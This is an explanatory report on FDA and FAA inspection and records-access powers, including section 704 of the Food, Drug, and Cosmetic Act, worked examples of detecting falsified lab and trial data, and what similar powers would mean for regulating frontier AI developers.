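# FDA and FAA inspection and information-access powers, and what comparable powers would mean for AI developers

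## Inspection powers and why they are proposed for AI developers

Inspection power is the legal authority of government officials to enter a site and examine what is there. Many American regulators have some form of it. Proposals for a regulator of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often follow the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The proposals also borrow information-access power, which lets officials obtain records, data or answers with or without a visit. Both powers let officials check a company's statements against evidence that the company does not fully control.

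### What the two agencies approve

With rare exceptions, a company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug or a biological product such as a vaccine. It must show that the product is safe and effective for its intended use, and that it can make the product to federal quality standards. Approval of a drug means the agency has judged that the benefits outweigh the risks for that use, according to the FDA's consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?*. The highest-risk medical devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need approval too. The FDA also inspects factories, often as part of a product application, to see whether they follow good manufacturing practice, the federal rules for running and controlling production, but it does not approve factories on their own.

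The FDA also inspects plants that make products it doesn't have to approve. Companies sell dietary supplements without the FDA first finding them safe, but the agency inspects the plants that make them. Infant formula needs no approval either, and FDA inspectors visit every formula plant at least once a year. A legislature can therefore give an agency the power to inspect a company without also requiring the agency's approval for the company's products, although AI proposals often combine the two.

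The FAA approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency first sets a certification basis, the list of requirements that the particular design must meet, and adds special conditions where needed. The manufacturer then drafts plans specifying which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance with each requirement. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build the design consistently. An airworthiness approval, as defined in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), certifies that an individual aircraft or part conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Much of this work consists of comparing a physical object with the paperwork that describes it, which is the part of aviation practice closest to what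 is proposed for AI developers.

### Why a regulator needs to check a firm's own data

Companies produce most of the evidence on which the FDA and FAA base their decisions. FDA experts evaluate manufacturers' laboratory, animal and human tests. According to an FDA page on product approval, the agency does not test products itself, although the consumer guide lists an exception for production lots of certain biological products. In aviation, the applicant supplies the engineering data and conducts the ground and flight tests. FAA staff check the findings, oversee the flights and do conformity inspections, which compare a prototype with its design documents.

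The arrangement is attractive because the firm that hopes to profit from the product pays to prove it safe, and that firm knows the product best. But the firm also decides what to measure and how to write up the result.

A company's own testing can miss a deadly hazard even when nobody falsifies a test. *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador's proposal for government approval of frontier AI models, opens with an example from 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors widely used against strep infections. The company's control laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. More than 100 people died before the FDA had retrieved the remaining stock. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which let the FDA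 inspect production facilities and required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Deliberate misreporting is the other danger. Salvador gives three reasons why an AI developer seeking approval might submit fraudulent results: the model is unsafe, the developer wants overwhelming evidence to win approval quickly, or an experiment has gone badly and the developer would prefer not to report it. He argues from incentives and offers no documented case. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop provide evidence from other industries in *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. They report that self-assessments, and audits by contractors hired by the firm, have consistently proved worse than audits by governments or accredited third parties. Several of the studies they cite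 concern financial auditing. Those studies give good reason to expect an effect in the same direction in AI, but little idea of its size.

### Five ways to get behind a company's account

The law tends to treat the following as separate powers, and an agency may have one without the others, although people often call any official scrutiny "inspection."

- Entering a site: an FDA inspector walks through a tablet factory and watches whether workers clean the machines between batches as the written procedure requires.
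- Demanding records: the agency asks a drug company for the individual patient data behind the averages in its trial summary.
- Requiring reports: a device maker has to tell the FDA when its product injures someone, whether or not anyone at the agency has asked.
- Witnessing or running tests: FAA staff oversee the flight tests of a new airliner and do not simply wait for the manufacturer's write-up.
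- Issuing a subpoena: an agency investigating a suspected cover-up formally orders a manufacturer to produce its engineers' emails, and can ask a court to enforce the order if the manufacturer refuses.

In practice, these tools differ in how much the company controls the evidence. A company that files a report decides, within the rules, what counts as an incident and how to describe it. When officials demand records, they choose what to ask for, but company staff still search the files. Officials visiting a site can notice things no one thought to ask about. A test produces new evidence that no search of the files could have turned up. A subpoena legally compels a response, but it mostly reaches what people have already written down or remember, and officials have to know enough to ask for it.

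Reporting is the cheapest of the five for a government to run, but Stein and Dunlop are wary of relying on it. They judge that the FDA's incident reports capture fewer risks than its reviews before sale and its monitoring requirements afterwards.

### What an AI regulator would want to verify

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that produces the weights or develops them further. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights while feeding the model a large body of data. Fine-tuning adjusts them again for a narrower purpose, such as acting as a helpful assistant, and reinforcement learning adjusts them based on how the model's attempts at a task are scored. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one.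 Pythia, a family of 16 public research models that Salvador mentions, has 154 checkpoints per model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Salvador would regulate models whose training uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold he took from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. A developer with 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Chips, speed and time all leave physical or commercial traces, such as purchase records and electricity bills, so it is much easier for an outsider to estimate how much computing was done than to establish what the chips were computing.

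A regulator would want to verify that training matched what the developer declared. A declaration might cover the amount of compute, the data, the stages of training and the tests at each checkpoint. The developer might then use twice the compute, leave in data it had promised to remove, or continue training after the last test it reported. Salvador wants the regulator to confirm that the reported run is genuine and that its scale, data and operations match what the regulator authorised. This check closely resembles an FAA conformity inspection and has the same limitation, since an aircraft can match its drawings and still be a bad design. But it has a practical advantage for AI, because an official can compare a run with its declaration before anyone settles what a safe run would look like. The Ada Lovelace Institute found broad agreement among experts at a 2023 roundtable that the field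 had no established state of the art for safe development.

The regulator would also want to verify that the developer protects the weights and the sites where it does its computing. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. Salvador points out that a finished model's weights are a single computer file, which a thief can take before the developer has released anything. He cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which found that security practices at the time were insufficient and that even large investments were unlikely to stop the best-resourced states. Protection therefore needs to include the data centres, every other place that holds a copy, employees' access credentials and the code that handles the model. A theft may also be harder to notice than that of a physical product, because the original file stays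 in place.

Testing a finished model can reveal what the model does, but it does not reliably reveal how the developer trained it and gives no assurance about who else has a copy. Recent federal efforts have concentrated on voluntary testing of this kind. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

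### Where the comparison with the FDA and FAA comes from

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than the current generation of models. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt published an article titled *An FDA for Algorithms* in 2017, and in 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors called in *Wired* for drug-style trials of algorithms. Interest rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That May, the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that the top priority should be a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment. In one federal consultation on AI accountability, the Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions that named the FDA as an inspiration. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework that would let the regulator audit companies applying for a licence.

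Most of these calls said little about how the FDA model would work for AI. *Safe before sale* addressed that question in December 2023. Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts, reviewed the literature, and compared foundation models (AI models that can serve a wide range of uses) with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. In their account, five features make FDA oversight work: wide-ranging access to information, scrutiny that rises with risk and novelty, direct engagement with developers throughout, a burden of proof that falls on the developer, and a balance between innovation and safety. They stress that these features work in combination. Adopting inspection alone would leave out the regulator's power to block a sale, which gives companies a reason to volunteer information.

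They also find that the FDA's approach fits foundation models poorly in one respect. Risks from medical products follow well-understood paths that start when the product reaches consumers, and the FDA can step in at that point. Risks from foundation models can arise and spread at several stages, so the regulator needs to see work from much earlier stages, including plans for large training runs.

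The paper's strongest statement about inspection is in its executive summary, which says that the FDA can inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems "at will". Stein and Dunlop cite no legal source for this, and the phrase is loose at best, because the statute limits what inspectors may examine, and when and how. The rest of the paper is more measured. It says that the law empowers the FDA to request evidence through audits, conduct inspections and check a firm's quality management system, the documented processes by which it controls design and production. It says only that the FDA can access internal emails "in some cases". Its one description of FDA staff reading such emails is in an invented example about a medical device, software that guides a robotic arm to draw blood, rather than a drug.

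Salvador built on that sentence in August 2024. His scheme follows the FAA more than the FDA because he thinks developing a new model resembles developing a new aircraft. In his view, both start with a design phase, followed by months of expensive production that yield something testable, then experiments, release and monitoring. He also cites the FAA's safety record of two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to the time of writing. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a design the FAA had certified.

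Under Salvador's scheme, a board of officials and independent experts would verify the developer's safety and security measures and its forecasts of what the model will be able to do before training could start. He argues that the FDA and FAA processes both show the importance of "broad powers of inspection and information access" for such work. He supports this with a footnote that quotes the "at will" sentence for the FDA and cites a chapter of Order 8110.4C, the FAA's document on type certification.

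According to its foreword, the FAA's *Order 8110.4C Chg. 6* (2017) sets procedures for FAA personnel and for people and organisations that the agency designates. Salvador cites a later edition, the FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7*, which mainly updates references to the agency's own departments. Such an order is good evidence of what FAA staff do during a certification project, but it does not by itself show what a manufacturer must let them see, since that obligation has to come from a statute or a regulation.

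These points affect how a legislature could give an AI regulator broad access, but they don't refute Salvador's conclusion that the regulator would need it. His proposed board would request all information relevant to its task, which might include training code, data and internal logs. If the FDA's and FAA's powers are narrower than he supposes, a law that copied them could leave the board unable to obtain information his scheme depends on. The sections on the two agencies compare both descriptions with the legal texts.

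## What FDA inspectors may see in a drug plant

Whether the FDA can inspect drug companies "at will" depends on section 704(a)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 374). This section gives FDA officials a basic power to enter and examine almost any place that makes goods the agency regulates, and a much wider power for a few kinds of goods, including drugs.

### The basic power and the wider power for drugs

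The basic power covers any factory, warehouse or other establishment that makes, processes, packs or holds food, drugs, medical devices, tobacco products or cosmetics for interstate commerce. Inspectors must show their credentials and give written notice to the owner or whoever is in charge. They may then enter at reasonable times and inspect the building and "all pertinent equipment, finished and unfinished materials, containers, and labeling". That list includes only physical objects, not records. With the basic power alone, an inspector in a tablet factory could find old powder caked inside a press but could not demand the cleaning log to learn how long it had been there.

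Congress made inspectors' access to records depend on the product. Inspectors can read a food company's records only when the case meets a separate standard set elsewhere in the Act. No such precondition applies to prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs for human use, devices or tobacco products. In a plant or consulting laboratory that handles these, inspectors can examine "all things therein", including records, files, papers, processes and controls, if they bear on whether a product is adulterated, misbranded or otherwise unlawful to sell, or on some other violation of the Act.

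Nearly every production and laboratory record meets that condition. The Act treats a drug as adulterated if the plant did not follow good manufacturing practice, even when nothing is wrong with the tablets, so these records bear on a possible violation. The condition would also cover an email in which a supervisor tells an analyst to rerun a failed test, but not one about the car park lease. On this reading, Stein and Dunlop were right that the FDA can get internal emails "in some cases".

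The paragraph does not mention copying a drug plant's records, although Congress included an express right to copy in neighbouring provisions, such as the one on infant formula. The paragraph also does not expressly require employees to answer questions.

Congress also made exemptions from the wider power for pharmacies, doctors who make up drugs for their own patients, and anyone who makes drugs "solely for use in research, teaching, or chemical analysis and not for sale". (Read literally, the statute now applies these exemptions to the sentence on cosmetics records instead. This looks like an oversight from a later amendment, since the list makes sense only for drugs and devices.) Lawmakers would need to think carefully about a research exemption in a law for AI developers, because a company can train a model and use it internally without selling access.

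### Five kinds of data that stay closed

Having opened "all things therein", Congress took five kinds of data back out. Three of the five exclusions have exceptions.

| Data closed to inspectors | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Financial data | Nothing |
| Sales data | Shipment data |
| Pricing data | Nothing |
| Personnel data | Qualifications of technical and professional staff who do work that the Act covers |
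| Research data | Data on new drugs, antibiotics, devices and tobacco products that are subject to reporting and inspection under FDA regulations, and equivalent data on other drugs and devices |

The small exceptions help an inspector who finds a bad batch. She needs to know where the company sent it, but not what the customer paid, and whether the person who tested it was trained to do so.

The exception for research data is the important one, and it has two parts. The data must relate to a new drug or one of the other listed products, and they must also be subject to reporting and inspection under regulations that the FDA has lawfully issued. Those regulations rest on other parts of the Act, chiefly the provisions on drugs in human trials and on record-keeping for drugs already on the market. Trial results for a drug that a company hopes to sell are therefore open. Laboratory notebooks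 on a compound that the company dropped before any human trial would ordinarily stay closed. (Congress has dealt with inspections of trial sites in a separate paragraph.)

The size of the exception thus depends on rules outside section 704. The research data exclusion matters far more for AI than the other four, because most of what a regulator would want to know about a training run is research data in the ordinary sense. If a legislature copied the exclusion without having reporting rules that trigger the exception, its inspectors could enter an AI developer's building but could not see data from its experiments.

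### How far "at will" is accurate

Section 704(a)(1) does not require the FDA to have a warrant, an appointment, a complaint or any suspicion of wrongdoing before it sends an inspector to a drug plant. It does not address whether the Constitution requires a warrant when a firm refuses entry.

The phrase is wrong about everything else. Inspectors must work "at reasonable times and within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner". Congress did not define "reasonable", so a company could dispute, for example, a demand for ten years of laboratory files by the next morning. The relevance condition and the five exclusions limit what inspectors may read.

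Inspectors must also give a separate notice for each inspection, though they can come and go on the same notice while the inspection lasts. They must begin and finish each inspection with reasonable promptness, so it would be hard to use one notice to keep inspectors in a plant permanently. An AI regulator that wanted staff inside a company throughout a training run of several months would need different statutory wording.

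### From the choice of plant to the warning letter

The FDA carries out three main kinds of drug-plant inspection, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A preapproval inspection checks that the data in a drug application are authentic and that the plant can make the product properly. The FDA may skip it if the plant has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product. A surveillance inspection covers a plant whose drugs are already on sale. A for-cause inspection follows a sign of trouble. In December 2022, for example, the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops. The infections led to deaths and loss of vision. FDA inspectors found that the manufacturer had not followed procedures for preventing microbial contamination.

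Until 2012 the law required a surveillance inspection of every domestic drug plant every two years, but had no such requirement for foreign plants. Congress replaced that rule with a schedule based on risk. The FDA now scores each plant on its type, history, products and time since the last inspection, as GAO explained in January 2022. Other things being equal, a maker of sterile injections ranks above a maker of ordinary tablets, because contamination in an injection does more harm. The FDA can rank only the plants it knows about. Agency officials told GAO that some foreign plants whose products reach America through a third country never register, and they believed the number was substantial.

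Ivy Sweeney, a deputy director of the FDA office that inspects drug plants, described an inspection visit at a conference in early 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*). Inspectors usually arrive during regular working hours and ask for the most responsible person on site. They show their credentials and hand over Form 482, the notice of inspection. They examine the production floor and then go through procedures and records. These include batch records, which show who weighed each ingredient in a particular batch, how the machines were set and what the tests found. At the end of each day the inspectors discuss their findings with the company, so the final list of findings should contain few surprises.

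If inspectors take samples, they must leave a receipt. Before they go, they must give the company a written report of any conditions suggesting that a product is filthy or decomposed, or that the plant made it in insanitary conditions. The FDA uses Form 483 for this report, and in practice its inspectors also list problems with testing and records. In a review of forms issued to Indian plants, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, described one company that retested samples whenever it disliked the results. At a Mylan Laboratories plant in Bangalore, workers recorded original data in erasable marker on laminated sheets, and inspectors found entries that seemed to have been erased and written over.

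A Form 483 contains one inspection team's observations, not the agency's ruling. Section 704 does not require the company to reply, but a written reply lets it dispute an observation or promise a correction before the FDA decides what to do. The FDA issued draft guidance on such replies in 2026, according to *INTERPHEX 2026 Recap*, a page by the consultancy Global Key Solutions.

The agency then puts the inspection into one of three classes:

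- No action indicated: the inspectors found no deficiencies, or only insignificant ones.
- Voluntary action indicated: they found deficiencies, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them.
- Official action indicated: the deficiencies are serious enough for the FDA to act.

Inspectors share enforcement decisions with other FDA staff. Under FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), which predates an October 2024 reorganisation of the inspectorate, the field division recommends an action and specialists at headquarters review it. If the specialists are inclined to reject the recommendation, the division has three business days to add to its case, using only information it already has.

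A common outcome is a warning letter, which sets out the violations publicly. The letter can come months after the inspection. Inspectors spent five days at the Indian plant of Patcos Cosmetics in July 2025, and the FDA sent its letter the following March, RAPS reported. The agency can also go further, as it did in an older case of suspect data at an Indian ingredient maker. It told the company it would withhold approval of new drugs made with the plant's ingredients and refuse the plant's shipments at the border until the company corrected the problems, according to RAPS.

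### A failed test that someone deleted

To see how these powers work together, suppose a plant makes a 50 mg blood-pressure tablet. The tablet's specification allows 95 to 105 percent of the stated dose, or 47.5 to 52.5 mg. Before the plant releases a batch, its laboratory tests a sample with a chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in the tablet and measures the amount of each.

At 9.14 one morning the sample tests at 46.5 mg, or 93 percent, and fails. The analyst deletes the result, prepares another sample from the same batch and at 11.40 gets 48 mg, or 96 percent. She enters 48 mg in the batch record and the plant ships the tablets. The average of the two results, 47.25 mg, is also below the limit, so the batch would not have passed if she had reported both.

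The batch record, which the company's staff wrote, shows one passing result. The inspector also asks for the chromatograph's log, in which the software automatically records every run and every deletion with a time and a user name. The log shows two runs that morning and one deletion, so she can see the batch record leaves out one of the runs.

Section 704 determines what an FDA inspector may see. Its basic inspection power lets her examine a chromatograph, but she needs the section's wider power to read the instrument's log. She may check whether an analyst had the right training, because the exclusion for personnel data does not cover qualifications, but she may not see the analyst's salary. She may see which wholesalers received a batch, but not what they paid.

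The inspector still doesn't know whether the tablets are weak, because the analyst may have prepared the first sample badly. The laboratory should have investigated the failure to find out, but it has no investigation on file. On Form 483, she would write that the laboratory deleted a failing result and reported a passing retest without explaining the difference. She would then search the log for deletions in other batches. *FDA warning letters target two firms in India for GMP violations* (Eglovitch, 2025) describes a real case of failure to investigate. After a four-day inspection in April 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to Cdymax, an ingredient maker in Bangalore, for not adequately investigating results that fell outside specification.

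The inspector succeeds here because the analyst could not alter the log. If the laboratory had switched logging off or run the first test on a hidden instrument, the inspector would have needed some other trace, such as a used vial or missing solvent. Records written in marker on a laminated sheet leave an inspector very little to compare with other evidence.

### How many plants the inspectors reach

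The FDA has far more drug plants to inspect than inspections to give them. GAO counted the agency's drug inspections for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

| Fiscal year | Foreign | Domestic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

Inspections collapsed in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, but the 2023 total was still 36 percent below the 2019 total. The FDA's list had 4,743 plants subject to inspection in January 2024, so there was fewer than one inspection in 2023 for every four plants. The rate was about 36 inspections per 100 plants in India and about 18 in China. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the FDA accepts some European regulators' reports in place of its own visits and GAO did not count those.

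Many plants have gone years without an inspection. RAPS relayed an Associated Press finding from September 2024 that the FDA was behind on inspecting about 2,000 plants in the United States and more than 340 in India and China. The 2,000 figure probably covers every country, since GAO counted only 1,980 domestic plants in total. That would still be about two-fifths of the FDA's list.

Staffing is a large part of the problem. GAO found that vacancies among the FDA's drug inspectors, whom it calls investigators, rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. The main pool has about 230 posts. Between October 2021 and June 2024 the FDA hired 105 people into it and lost 105, the equivalent of almost half the pool. In the FDA's China office, seven of nine posts were empty. Investigators leave over travel, pay, workload and poor training, and the FDA told GAO that it had no full plan for the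 travel and workload problems because the likely remedies would mean fewer inspections. GAO reports that fully training a new investigator may take two to three years.

There is little sign that this has changed much since. GAO's *FDA* (2026) linked earlier trouble with recruiting, retaining and training staff to deficiencies in the agency's oversight of food and drugs. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs, and GAO did not yet know the effect. Sweeney's *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025) reported that the drug inspectorate had 210 investigators in October 2025, close to the mid-2024 number. In early 2026 Sweeney said that the agency hoped to add about 45 investigators and had not managed to visit plants every two years.

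Foreign food inspections have done worse, falling to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic, according to Waldman and Roberts (2025) in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*. About two dozen current and former officials blamed staff cuts. Yet the FDA (2026) counts more than 17,000 inspections across all the products it regulates in fiscal 2025, up from the roughly 15,000 a year it had been citing. These figures don't show how drug plant inspections changed.

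The result of an inspection also depends on the investigator. A congressional analysis of inspection records from 2014 to 2024 found that some investigators reported problems at nearly every site while others rarely cited any, even in countries with a history of quality failures, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *10 companies hit by FDA’s 2025 inspection crackdown*. Some of the difference may come from assignments, since investigators sent to worse plants will find more problems. But differences this large make it hard to treat a clean report as evidence that a plant met a fixed standard.

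There is less evidence that inspections improve drugs than that they find faults. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, led a study of monthly inspections in five foreign regions from 2012 to 2022. It concluded that the pause in inspections during the pandemic may have harmed drug quality, according to *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023). One of her co-authors, David Ridley, argues in Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* that more testing of the drugs themselves would be among the best ways to hold manufacturers accountable.

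Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand found that unfavourable inspection outcomes were associated with fewer later shortages, contrary to a 2016 GAO report. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), the announcement from their business school, presents this as a refutation of GAO. The association weakens the common objection that strict inspections cause shortages by pushing plants to stop production, but it cannot show that the inspections prevented shortages.

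### Visits with and without warning

The FDA generally inspects domestic drug plants without warning, but it has usually given foreign plants weeks or months of notice. Sweeney gives practical reasons for this, including visas, translators, safety and the cost of a wasted trip. Inspectors abroad do not issue Form 482, except at US military facilities. In practice, the FDA's power over a foreign plant comes from its control of the American market, since it can act against a company that refuses or delays an inspection.

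The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) reports that in 2013 Altaf Lal, the new head of the FDA's India office, found some Indian drug companies using advance notice of inspections to prepare falsified records and arrange inspectors' hotels, golf and trips to the Taj Mahal. Lal persuaded headquarters to try inspections at short notice or none, with travel booked through the US embassy to prevent leaks.

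The first, in January 2014, was at a plant owned by Ranbaxy, which had pleaded guilty the year before to felonies over falsified drug data. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal feared that news of the visit had leaked, so he moved it from Monday to Sunday. Two inspectors walked into the laboratory and found dozens of workers backdating forms, and a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge. At another plant, inspectors found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

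During the pilot, the share of Indian inspections ending in "official action indicated" rose by almost 60 percent, according to Eban. She gives neither the starting rate nor the number of inspections. The rise could be, for example, from 10 in every 100 inspections to about 16. The pilot changed more than the notice period, since it also stopped involving the companies in travel arrangements and kept the schedule secret.

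The choice of plants could also have a strong effect on the rate. In GAO's data, the share of all FDA drug inspections with that rating rose from 13 to 30 percent between fiscal 2019 and 2021, although the number of inspections with that rating did not rise. With routine visits on hold, a larger share of inspections went to plants where the FDA already had a reason to look. The 60 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much surprise adds. The Sunday visit is much stronger evidence that some companies forged records for inspectors, and that arriving early could catch them doing it.

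The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015, saying only that it had decided to do so after an evaluation. In March 2022 it began another in India and China, this time with a comparison group. It plans about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. GAO reports that the agency will compare the inspectors' observations, the time and money each visit took, and surveys of the investigators. By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced. Two of the early unannounced visits in India did not lead to an inspection, one because the company had gone out of business and the other because staff at the plant said it was not ready.

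In this pilot, "unannounced" inspections can come with up to 72 hours' notice. One FDA investigator told Eban of the Indian plants, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." If many of the visits come with the full three days' notice, the comparison will understate what inspections with no notice can reveal.

In May 2025 the FDA announced, without waiting for the results, that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections for food and medical products. It also said it would clarify its rules so that investigators refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old practice of warning foreign companies before inspections a "double standard". The agency said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with that warning.

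That ratio covers all FDA products, and ratings of drug plants show a less clear divide. In the agency's drug quality report for fiscal 2024, 87 percent of plants in India had one of the two acceptable ratings, compared with 93 percent in China, 92 percent in the United States and 98 percent in Europe, according to RAPS. The figures use each plant's most recent rating, as FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* notes, so some may date from years earlier. They support closer attention to India, but not a general claim that foreign drug plants are twice as bad.

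The FDA made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. The pilot meant to measure the value of these inspections was about 62 percent complete in March 2026, only slightly further along than in October 2025. For safety, each unannounced visit in the pilot takes two investigators, while most inspections used to take one. The FDA has just over 200 investigators in all, so sending a second one on these visits leaves fewer to inspect other plants.

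## How the FDA checks trial data, records and computer systems

A drug company's factory holds only part of the evidence for its product. The results the FDA relies on to approve a drug come from hospitals, contract laboratories and statisticians' computers, and an inspector might see none of them at the factory. Two other paragraphs of section 704 give the agency access to this evidence, with 704(a)(4) letting it demand records remotely and 704(a)(5) letting its inspectors enter the places that run or analyse studies.

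### Demanding records from a distance

Under section 704(a)(4), as it stands in the U.S. Code, the FDA can require a drug or device maker to provide records or other information before or instead of an inspection, at the company's expense. The agency must describe what it wants and explain why it is asking without a visit. For example, it might request a year of batch records for one tablet because a pending application names the plant. It can ask a drug plant only for what an inspector could have examined on site, so the limits on plant inspections also apply to these requests.

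The company must answer within a "reasonable timeframe". In its staff manual on remote assessments, the FDA (2025) treats 15 calendar days as reasonable, or 30 if the company must translate the records. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools* that separate guidance on plants named in pending applications mentions 15 and 30 business days. The FDA can set a shorter deadline in either case. Each request carries a warning that failing to comply may violate the Act.

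To guard against false records, the manual says staff may ask the most responsible person at the company to sign a statement that the information is accurate and reliable. If the company says a record doesn't exist, staff can ask someone to attest to that too. A signature makes it harder for an executive to blame a clerk later, but it is still the company's word. The FDA's receipt confirms only that the records arrived, and states that the agency has not accepted them as complete or accurate.

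### What the FDA may require remotely

The FDA calls any examination that it conducts entirely from a distance a remote regulatory assessment. It began using them when the pandemic stopped travel, and it issued final guidance in June 2025. An assessment does not count as an inspection, so the company gets no Form 482 at the start and no Form 483 at the end, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025). The agency may still give it a written list of observations. Some assessments are mandatory and others need the company's consent:

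| What the FDA wants | From whom | Must they comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Records that an inspector could examine on site | Makers of drugs and devices; sites that run or analyse studies | Yes |
| Records of checks on foreign suppliers | Food importers | Yes |
| Other records | Any company, including food producers and tobacco companies | No |
| Live video, video calls or screen sharing | Any company | No |

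A company can legally decline a voluntary assessment. But the FDA may then decide to inspect, and the company cannot refuse an inspection, as RAPS's *FDA updates guidance on remote regulatory assessments* explained when the agency published its 2024 draft.

Access to databases is harder to classify. RAPS reported that, under the draft, the FDA might request read-only access in either kind of assessment. However, section 704(a)(4) requires a company to provide records in electronic or physical form and does not mention giving officials access to a computer system. Congress put the duty to give that access in section 704(a)(5), which covers visits.

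Outsiders can't easily judge how well remote assessments work. As Ropes & Gray point out, the FDA publishes a great deal of data about inspections but nothing comparable about remote assessments, so outsiders don't know how many it conducts or what it finds. Live video has an obvious weakness, because someone at the company holds the camera and can influence what the FDA sees.

### Entering the sites that run studies

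Congress added section 704(a)(5) in December 2022. It covers the sponsor (the company that submits the application), its contractors, the boards that review the ethics of trials, and anyone else who conducts a relevant study. The older power over records applies to consulting laboratories and other places where someone makes, processes, packs or holds drugs. That wording fits a factory better than a contractor that analyses trial results and never handles the drug.

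At these sites, inspectors can see all records related to the conduct, results and analysis of the study and to the protection of the people or animals in it. The site must let them copy the records and examine the equipment and procedures that produced the data. It must also give them access to any electronic system it uses to hold, process, analyse or transfer the data.

This provision limits inspections to studies that support or relate to an application, other human trials of drugs and devices, and safety work on products already on sale. The FDA can add other submissions when it finds that public health warrants an inspection. The exclusion for research data that limits inspections of drug plants does not, by its wording, apply here. Inspectors must still act reasonably, and existing protections for trade secrets remain in force.

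Congress said that the 2022 paragraph "clarifies" the FDA's authority and should not be read to imply that the agency lacked the power before. The FDA had already been inspecting trial sites for years, and its 2025 guidance replaced information sheets from 2006 and 2010 on such inspections. The 2022 text is therefore better evidence of what Congress thought it should spell out than of any expansion in the agency's power. A new AI regulator would have no earlier powers to rely on, so its statute would need to cover contractors and computer systems from the start.

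The FDA's guidance *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) advises sites to be ready to give inspectors access to their electronic systems on arrival. Inspectors can also view audit trails, which are automatic logs of who changed what and when. The FDA generally announces these visits in advance, both in the US and abroad, so that the right people and records will be there. Inspectors can arrive unannounced if advance notice might affect what they find.

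In fiscal 2025 the FDA sent 16 warning letters to trial investigators or sponsors after inspections of this kind, according to *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026). Hartmann and Oestreich counted 135 inspection-based letters in all for drugs and biological products.

### Following one number back to the patient

Imagine a trial in which 100 patients at one hospital take a new blood-pressure drug. The summary table in the application reports that their blood pressure fell by an average of 10.0 points after 12 weeks. An inspector picks patient 47 and follows that patient's contribution backwards:

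1. The summary table gives only the average for all 100 patients.
2. The dataset has a row for each patient. Patient 47 started at 158 and finished at 140, a fall of 18.
3. The case report form, on which hospital staff enter each patient's results for the sponsor, also gives the final reading as 140.
4. The patient's chart, which a nurse filled in during the visit, has 152, a fall of only 6.

The mismatch between the form and the chart could have an innocent explanation. Someone may have mistyped the number, or a doctor may have taken a second reading and forgotten to add it to the chart. The inspector opens the form's audit trail and sees that the trial coordinator entered 152 on the day of the visit, then changed it to 140 eleven weeks later, two days before the sponsor closed the database. The original entry matched the chart, so it wasn't a typing error. The coordinator has to explain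 the change, and the inspector can look up every other change made under the same user name.

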